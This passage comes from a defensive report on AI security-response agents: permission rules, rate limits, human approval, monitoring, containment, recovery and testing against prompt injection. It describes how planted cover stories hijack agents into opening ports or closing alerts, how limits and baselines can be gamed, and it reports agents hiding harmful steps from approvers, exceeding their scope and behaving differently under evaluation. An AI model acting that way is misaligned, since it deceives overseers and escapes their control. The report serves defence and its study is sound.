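CaMeL is less protective when the program makes a decision based on untrusted text. Suppose the program isolates the laptop if the second model classifies the command as malicious. An attacker who fools that model still can't add a new action, but can prevent or trigger the isolation. Triage consists largely of such decisions, so CaMeL would protect an agent's tools better than its verdicts.

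CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted attacks, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss could be larger in security investigations, because investigators often can't decide on the next step until they have read the last result. According to the 2026 Sophos article in SC Media, no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL by then, and no version was ready for production use.

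### An illustrative set of permissions

The table below applies these principles to a response agent in an ordinary office. The numbers are examples, and a hospital or factory would need different ones.

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an alert | Allow | The agent cannot do triage without it, and reading does little harm if the agent cannot send data out |
| Read secrets, such as passwords and keys | Refuse | Nobody can take back a leaked secret, and separate software can use a key on the agent's behalf |
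| Block an outside address temporarily | Allow for one hour, except for a protected list | The block soon expires, but an attacker may try to get an essential service blocked |
| Isolate a laptop | Allow five an hour, for four hours each | A delay could let an intruder spread, while a mistake usually affects one employee |
| Isolate a domain controller | Require a person's approval | A mistake could stop staff throughout the company from logging in |
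| Change access rights | Refuse to grant any, and require approval to remove them | A new right could give an attacker lasting access or let the agent expand its own powers |
| Disable logging | Refuse | It would hide both the intruder's actions and the agent's mistakes, and containment does not require it |

The rules depend on the target as well as the type of action. Isolating a laptop affects one person, but isolating a domain controller may affect thousands. A compromised domain controller is also an emergency, so the agent should prepare the isolation and call someone immediately.

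Undoing an action needs its own permission. An agent that can release isolated laptops is useful after a false alarm, but an attacker could use that permission to get a compromised laptop back on the network. In this scheme, only a person or the expiry timer can release a machine, and the timer runs in software that the agent can't control.

The protected list for address blocking would include DNS servers and important suppliers. It can't cover everything, because many unrelated businesses share addresses through cloud providers. The one-hour expiry limits the harm when the agent blocks an address that should have been on the list.

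### How many machines the agent can isolate at once

The hourly limit and the expiry time together set a maximum. Suppose that the gate permits no more than five isolations in any 60-minute period. At 4 p.m., every laptop that the agent still has in isolation must have been isolated since noon, because earlier isolations have expired. Those four hours allow at most

5 isolations per hour × 4 hours = 20 laptops.

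The calculation is the same at any time of day. Without an expiry time, the agent could have 120 laptops isolated after 24 hours. An expiry time limits the number isolated at once to 20, though the agent could still disrupt 120 different people in a day.

If the gate's limit resets at the start of each clock hour, the agent could isolate five laptops at 12:59 p.m. and five more in each of the next four clock hours, and all 25 would still be offline at 4:30 p.m. The gate must also count extensions as new isolations, or the agent could keep renewing old ones while adding more.

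The limit would rarely interfere with normal work. Even under the constant attacks in Canale's simulation, the agent averaged less than one isolation an hour. But an attacker could fake five attacks to use up the limit before starting a real one. Ptacek and Newsham described a similar tactic, in which attackers fill a router's limited space for filters. So the gate should immediately send the sixth request to a person instead of discarding it. During a fast-moving attack, that person may need to raise the limit.

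Expiry can also help an intruder. If the agent correctly isolates a compromised laptop at 1 a.m. and nobody looks at it, the laptop returns to the network at 5 a.m. A company without night staff might choose a longer expiry time, but doubling it to eight hours also doubles the maximum to 40 laptops.

### What human approval can and cannot do

A person may know something the agent doesn't, such as that the finance team is closing the accounts tonight and needs its server. In the trial by Nyberg and colleagues, human operators caused far less disruption than the automated agents. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends human approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. It adds that designers or operators must decide when approval is required, because an agent that makes this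 decision could skip approval.

Waiting for approval gives up much of the speed that makes automatic containment worthwhile. Meta acknowledges that approval may be disruptive or ineffective for agents that run in the background, as a response agent does at night. It is usually better to isolate a laptop first and have someone review the decision afterwards.

Approvers also get tired and start to approve requests automatically. In Canale's simulation, an analyst who approved every isolation without reading the request would have been right about seven times in eight, and might not have noticed that the reviews no longer caught mistakes. Meta mentions users who blindly confirm a warning but does not measure how often this happens. Asking for fewer approvals should help, which is another reason to let the agent handle small, reversible actions alone.

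A careful approver can still be misled if the screen shows only the agent's own explanation. That explanation may be based on a planted cover story, or it may omit the harmful step, as GPT-5.6 Terra's did in Shaw's test.

The approval screen should show facts that the model did not write. If the agent asks to isolate a machine, these would include the exact command, the machine's role according to the inventory, the services that depend on it and the original sensor record. The approval should apply only to that command and that machine, so the agent has to ask again if it changes either one.

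The joint guidance suggests that several agents could approve moderately risky actions together, with a person also approving the most serious ones. Group approval offers less protection if the agents use the same model and read the same hostile text, because one cover story could fool them all. In NetInjectBench, the reviewing model let some unsafe actions through even though it never received the hostile text.

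### How the official and industry guidance compares

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. AWS has matched several of these risks, including tool misuse, supply-chain problems and unexpected code execution, to its own products. A summary of the list by the security vendor Penligent also covers poisoned memory and the abuse of identities and privileges. Designers can use the list to check whether they have overlooked a type of attack.

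The joint guidance has much more detail on design. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from four other countries. In September 2026, SANS and AWS published guidance for companies that run or are developing agents. According to AWS's *Agentic security*, this guidance recommends temporary credentials with limited permissions. It also advises against combining sensitive data, untrusted content and external communication in one component, which is close to Meta's rule.

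The table shows how much evidence supports the main recommendations.

| Recommendation | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check every action outside the model | Joint guidance, SANS and AWS | Tested in NetInjectBench, where a gate stopped all unapproved changes in a simulation |
| Filter inputs for prompt injection | Joint guidance | Tested with mixed results, and Nasr and colleagues bypassed several filters |
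| Have a second agent review actions | Joint guidance | Tested in NetInjectBench, where it reduced unsafe actions but did not eliminate them |
| Give agents minimal permissions | Joint guidance, SANS and AWS | Yang and colleagues showed that agents often choose excessive access, but did not measure the harm avoided by removing it |
| Use short-lived credentials | Joint guidance, SANS and AWS | Supported by thefts of long-lived tokens, not by a controlled test |
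| Keep logs and backups out of reach | Joint guidance, SANS and AWS | Supported by reasoning, not by a controlled test |
| Require approval for high-impact actions | Joint guidance, SANS and AWS | Human operators did well in one small trial, but nobody there was trying to deceive them |

The lack of experiments matters less for rules that limit an agent's access, because an agent without a key to the backups cannot use that key to delete them. It matters more for human approval, because the value of approval depends on how people behave when they are busy, tired or misled.

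SANS and AWS call denying tool calls by default the most critical design pattern for securing agents, according to Help Net Security, and the experiments support that emphasis. They would also send high-impact actions to a person regardless of the agent's confidence, which is sensible, but let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. Limits on the action itself are a better reason to let it run unattended, because a model's stated confidence can be meaningless. Canale's small model gave 0.9 every time.

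The joint guidance is stricter about which jobs agents should do. It tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would rule out most automatic containment in a SOC. In July, after OpenAI's testing agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was somewhat more permissive, saying that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence. It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses, keep human approval for high-impact actions and increase autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards improved.

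That advice depends on knowing when an agent is ready for more autonomy. According to the joint guidance, current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

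## Monitoring, containing and testing a deployed agent

Security teams often catch intruders by noticing something unusual, such as a sign-in from the wrong country or a program nobody installed. A hijacked response agent may show no such signs, because it makes changes through the normal interface with its own credential. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that actions under a trusted agent's identity produce audit logs that "appear legitimate", which delays detection. They compare a compromised agent to an insider who misuses real access while seeming to work normally.

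Unlike most insiders, a security agent may also decide which alerts a person sees. Suppose a cover story leads the agent to open a firewall port, and another tool raises an alert about the change. If the same agent triages that alert, it will see a known account doing its usual job and may close the alert without being deceived again. Alerts about the agent therefore need to go to a person, or at least to a system the agent cannot influence.

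Shared accounts make a hijack even harder to trace and stop. Roughly a fifth of organisations let AI agents use shared credentials or agent accounts with extensive permissions, according to a survey by the identity company Okta, reported by Cybersecurity Dive. If an agent shares an account with three analysts, revoking the credential locks out the analysts too.

### Records outside the agent's control

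Suppose an analyst notices on Friday that the firewall has allowed traffic to an unknown address since Tuesday, and that the response agent's account made the change. The agent's own explanation is of little use because text planted by an attacker may have influenced it, so the analyst needs information from other software.

| Question | Record | What should write it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent read, and who wrote it? | The exact text of each alert, log field and memory note, with its source | The software that fetches data for the agent |
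| What did it ask to do? | The complete tool call, including the target | The software that receives the call |
| Why did the system allow it? | The rule that matched and the facts it relied on | The policy gate |
| Whose authority did it use? | The credential and the identity behind it | The service that issues credentials |
| What changed? | The setting before and after | The firewall |

The analyst needs the first record to tell a hijack from an ordinary mistake and to search for other alerts that contain the same text, and needs the last to know exactly what to reverse. The records should also share a request number, because clocks on different machines differ and an agent can make several changes in a second.

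Comparing the records can reveal an attack that no single record shows. If the firewall lists a change under the agent's credential but the policy gate has no matching request, someone has probably used the credential without going through the gate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check the agent's reports against system logs.

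*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. It recommends recording the whole sequence of steps that led to the incident. For security incidents, it also recommends recording reads from and writes to the agent's memory, which can expose tampering, and any delegation of work between agents, which can help locate the original breach.

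A team has to collect all this evidence before an incident. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) warns that anything not collected by then will not exist when the team investigates. Saul, who runs the AWS team that helps customers respond to attacks, finds that customers often lack records of prompts, model versions and agents' decisions.

The EU's AI Act sets only a weak minimum for logging. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, it requires logs to be kept for at least six months but does not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Six months may also be too short if an attacker plants false notes gradually and the team recognises the compromise late. The logging duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the EU has postponed them until at least December 2027.

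Detailed records create risks because they can contain customers' data and passwords. Pustozerova's experts also warned of attacks on the reporting systems. The records preserve the planted text too, so it could hijack a second AI model that reads them to investigate the first hijack.

### Warning signals

Some actions are suspicious even if they happen only once. A response agent rarely has a good reason to switch off logging or grant access rights, so a person should review every attempt, including those the policy gate blocks. The gate stops that change, but the attacker's next request may be one the rules permit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise prioritizing cases where a guardrail fires or a human reviewer denies an action.

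Sudden changes in volume are easy to detect. In a Mandiant case summarised by Help Net Security, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. That is over four calls a second, so a simple counter could have stopped it within the first minute. Mandiant recommends monitoring calls between applications, access to sensitive systems and outgoing network traffic.

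The share of alerts that the agent closes is a less sensitive signal. Suppose an agent normally closes 900 of 1,000 alerts a day. If the alerts were independent of each other, chance alone would move that number by up to about 19 either way on most days. An attacker who needs the agent to close three alerts would not noticeably affect the total. A jump to 980 would stand out, but a burst of false alarms could also cause it.

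Analysts can recheck a random sample of closed alerts, but a small sample will probably miss rare errors. If three alerts were wrongly closed, a 5% sample has a 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, chance of including at least one of them. It makes more sense to recheck every closed alert of the most serious types and sample the rest. The team can also add copies of past attacks to the queue and check whether the agent closes them.

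A monitor should check where the agent found the target of an action and whether the action would help or hinder whoever wrote that text. If the agent asks to block an address that appears in an attacker's command, it is probably doing its job, but if it asks to allow traffic to that address, the attacker has probably influenced it.

### False alarms from ordinary AI use

A monitor that flags everything unusual an AI agent does will mostly flag legitimate work. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) examined about 16.9 million alerts reviewed by Intezer, which sells automated triage. About 73,000 of them (0.43%) involved AI tools, mainly coding agents whose actions resembled an intrusion, such as reading stored credentials or opening command lines.

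Fishbein classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise and 5.8% as genuine risks, such as an agent running with its permission checks switched off. Only 0.02%, about 15 alerts, were real attacks, and none came from a company's own agent. The figures describe alerts set off by everyday use of AI, so they are weak evidence of how often attackers target security agents. They also depend on Intezer's classification of its own data.

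The post also reports that these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, but it applies the figure to AI's share of all alerts in one passage and to the number of AI-related alerts in another. Both can be correct only if the total number of alerts stayed constant. The conclusion gives an 18-fold rise in six months, whereas 685% is nearly eightfold, though the longer period might explain the difference. Intezer was also adding customers during the study, which could account for some of the growth.

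Intezer's system automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts, although it judged only 79.8% benign. It must have closed at least 1.9% of them, or about 1,400 alerts, without a benign verdict, and Fishbein does not explain why.

Fishbein reasonably advises security teams to tune the detection rules that cause the most noise, but a rule that ignores all activity by AI agents would also ignore a hijacked agent. An exception should cover only a specific agent doing a specific job on specific machines, so that the agent still triggers an alert when it does something else.

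### Thirty days of normal behaviour

To recognise unusual behaviour, a team needs a baseline of what the agent normally does. The SANS and AWS guidance, as summarised by Help Net Security, recommends starting with the highest-risk agents and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules. Models of human behaviour work poorly for agents, because an agent may take seconds to make a series of requests that would take a person an hour.

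The riskiest agents are running during those 30 days, a weakness Help Net Security also notes. A new agent has no history to compare its actions with. If an attacker has already planted a false note in the agent's memory, the baseline includes the effects as normal behavior, and later monitoring compares the agent's actions with that compromised baseline.

A month is also too short to measure how often an agent takes rare actions. If an agent isolates no servers in 30 days, its true rate could still be as high as one every ten days, at the usual 95% confidence limit. An isolation on day 31 would therefore be only weak evidence of a hijack, even though isolating a server is the kind of powerful action a team most wants to judge correctly.

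The baseline also goes out of date. AWS notes that model updates, revised prompts and new tools can change an agent's behaviour. It recommends baselines that adapt as the agent evolves, but a patient attacker could exploit this by making the agent close slightly more alerts each week until the higher number counts as normal. Keeping a copy of the original baseline would help expose a gradual shift.

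A team can avoid some of these problems by giving the agent only read access for the first month and by replaying past incidents with known outcomes. The replays give the team some examples of rare actions without exposing live systems. Fixed rules in a policy gate need no baseline, so they work from the first day.

### Containing a compromised agent

Help Net Security describes SANS and AWS as recommending containment on four layers at once. The team revokes the agent's credentials and sessions, blocks its outgoing connections, disables its tools and freezes its state, and restricts data access while increasing logging. Automation can do this almost simultaneously. People working by hand need an order, and the repairs have to come afterwards in any case:

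1. Revoke the agent's credentials and end its open sessions.
2. Cut its outgoing connections.
3. Disable its tools and pause any requests waiting in a queue.
4. Reverse its harmful changes.
5. Re-examine the alerts it closed.

Revoking credentials comes first because it works even before anyone has found the cause. It also stops a thief who is using the agent's token from another machine, which disconnecting the agent would not. Disconnecting the agent comes next because it could still send out data it has already read. Queued requests matter because another program might later carry them out with its own credential.

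*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers compromises that stay dormant until something triggers them. It recommends similar first steps, plus making shared storage read-only and isolating the affected machines so that malicious instructions cannot spread to other agents.

Stopping an agent abruptly can also do damage. If the agent is halfway through replacing passwords, some systems will have the new ones and others the old. Saul describes customers who improvised their response and caused more harm than the attacker. He recommends deciding beforehand how to stop each component, how that would harm the business and who has the authority to accept that harm.

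SANS and AWS also recommend circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when it crosses a set threshold. An attacker who learned the threshold could push the agent past it to disable the defence. When signals are ambiguous, it may be safer for the breaker to remove only the agent's write access so it can still investigate.

### Repairing what the agent did

The team should save copies of planted text and false memories before deleting them. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, lists logs, conversation history, retrieved data and memory among the evidence to preserve. Deleting a false note without saving a copy may remove the only clue to which other alerts or agents it affected.

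The team should use the firewall and account systems' own records to undo the hijacked agent's changes. It should first close newly opened ports and revoke new access rights, since an attacker may be using them. It should be more careful with isolated machines, because the agent may have isolated some of them correctly before or during the hijack, and releasing them all at once could put an intruder back on the network.

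Restoring a saved copy of the agent may not be enough to make it secure. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) argues that a system can restore every recorded state correctly and still be insecure, because the relationships between those states have changed. For example, an agent restored to Monday's state could still hold an approval that a manager withdrew on Tuesday. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that deletion is complete only for the copies and by-products that investigators have found, and recommends testing afterwards whether the original attack still works.

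Re-examining closed alerts may take the longest. If an agent closes 70 alerts a day and the team discovers the hijack three weeks after it began, there are 1,470 alerts to review. At ten minutes each, they would take 245 hours, or about six weeks of one analyst's time. The team should start with the most serious alert types and any alerts connected to machines that the agent changed. Running the same model over the backlog could repeat its mistakes.

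There is little research on how well these measures work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reviewed 452 safeguards for AI agents and classed only 14 (3.1%) as corrective and 2 (0.4%) as recovery measures. Across all safeguards, researchers had not evaluated 382 of the 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard. In 32 (11.5%) of the 278 pairings they had evaluated, the safeguard gave strong protection.

### Defending the network while the agent is off

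Containing the agent does not stop the attacker, who may have hijacked it to get the defence switched off. Endpoint software, firewalls and detection rules should keep working without the model. Fixed playbooks can still isolate a laptop after a clear signal if they use their own credentials and don't depend on the agent's verdict.

Analysts then have to take over triage, and a company that has reduced its staff may not be able to cope. In Canale's simulation, people had more than 12 times as many alerts to review without automatic containment as with it. The team needs an order of priority for triage, set in advance, extra people it can call on, and enough regular practice that analysts can still investigate by hand.

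Even fully staffed teams miss alerts. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) covers a survey of 250 security professionals by Prophet Security. On average, their teams left 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that an ignored alert had later become a serious incident. The figures are self-reported and don't measure how many ignored alerts were attacks. But switching the agent off also carries a risk, so a team should not keep it off longer than necessary.

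The agent should get its authority back in stages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends replacing credentials, checking the policy rules and running test cases before gradually restoring network access. A security agent could first return as a read-only tool, then make recommendations, and finally regain the power to isolate laptops.

### How ready organisations think they are

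Saviynt's *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* (2026) surveyed 235 chief information security officers, chief information officers and other senior security leaders at US and UK companies with at least 5,000 employees. Of these, 47% said they had seen AI agents behave in unintended or unauthorised ways, and only 5% said they felt confident that they could contain a compromised agent.

These percentages correspond to about 110 and 12 people. The report does not give the wording of the question behind either figure. "Unintended" behaviour could include anything from a strange answer to a deleted database, and a respondent who felt fairly confident might have fallen outside the 5%. The survey also counts chatbots, copilots and other applications built on language models as "AI identities", so it does not measure security agents specifically.

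Saviynt reports that 86% of security leaders "lack or don't enforce" access policies for AI. Only 42% said they have no policy yet. The 86% also counts the 36% who have partial policies and the 8% who don't know.

Saviynt gives a margin of error of 6.4 percentage points, but this covers only chance variation in a random sample, not errors from vague questions or from who chose to respond. Saviynt also sells software for managing these identities, so it has an interest in alarming results.

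Other surveys find that agents often exceed their limits, including the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (April 2026). A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about. Token Security, which sells tools for discovering such agents, paid for that survey and helped write the questions. The results make it plausible that the problem is common, but they are poor estimates of how common. None of the surveys tested whether anyone could contain an agent.

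### A test programme

A company can test its security agent on a copy of its own system, with the same prompts, permissions and logging as the live agent. Testers should put attack text in fields that an outsider can write to, such as a username or web request, and pass it through the real logging software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that models may behave differently during evaluations, so the test cases should look like ordinary work.

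The attackers should see some results and get several tries, because this more than doubled the success of Canale's adaptive attacker against the weaker model. The team should also reserve some types of attack for testing and never use them in tuning or training, because an agent that recognises known attacks may not recognise new ones.

Every hostile test case needs a harmless control without the planted text, as in Nakibly and Babo's experiment. The test should also include plenty of ordinary work, such as an engineer using emergency access during a real fault.

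The main score should be the number of attacks that the agent hides completely. A closure rate, such as Intezer's 81.7%, doesn't show how many attacks were among the closed alerts. Counting wrongly closed alerts can overstate how many attacks were missed, because another alert may still reveal the same attack. The test also has to be large, because ruling out that the agent completely hides more than 1% of attacks takes about 300 independent attacks with none completely hidden.

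Wrongful actions need a separate count that records how many people each one affected and how long it took to reverse, because ten laptops offline for five minutes may matter less than one payment server offline for an hour.

Finally, the team should time its response from the agent's first harmful action until every old credential stops working. SANS and AWS use a related measure called "attack surface minutes", which is how long a weakness can be exploited before controls contain it. An agent as fast as Mandiant's runaway accounting agent could make about 2,500 calls during a ten-minute delay. A policy gate that allowed only five isolations an hour would limit the agent to five isolations in that time.

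The team should also measure how long it takes to reverse the harmful changes, recheck the closed alerts and restore normal service. *SoK* recommends turning each real incident into a permanent test and holding regular exercises to reduce the time to containment. AWS advises retesting after model updates, and teams should also retest after introducing a new prompt or tool. At least one drill should take place at night without warning, with the agent's credentials revoked and only the on-call staff available.
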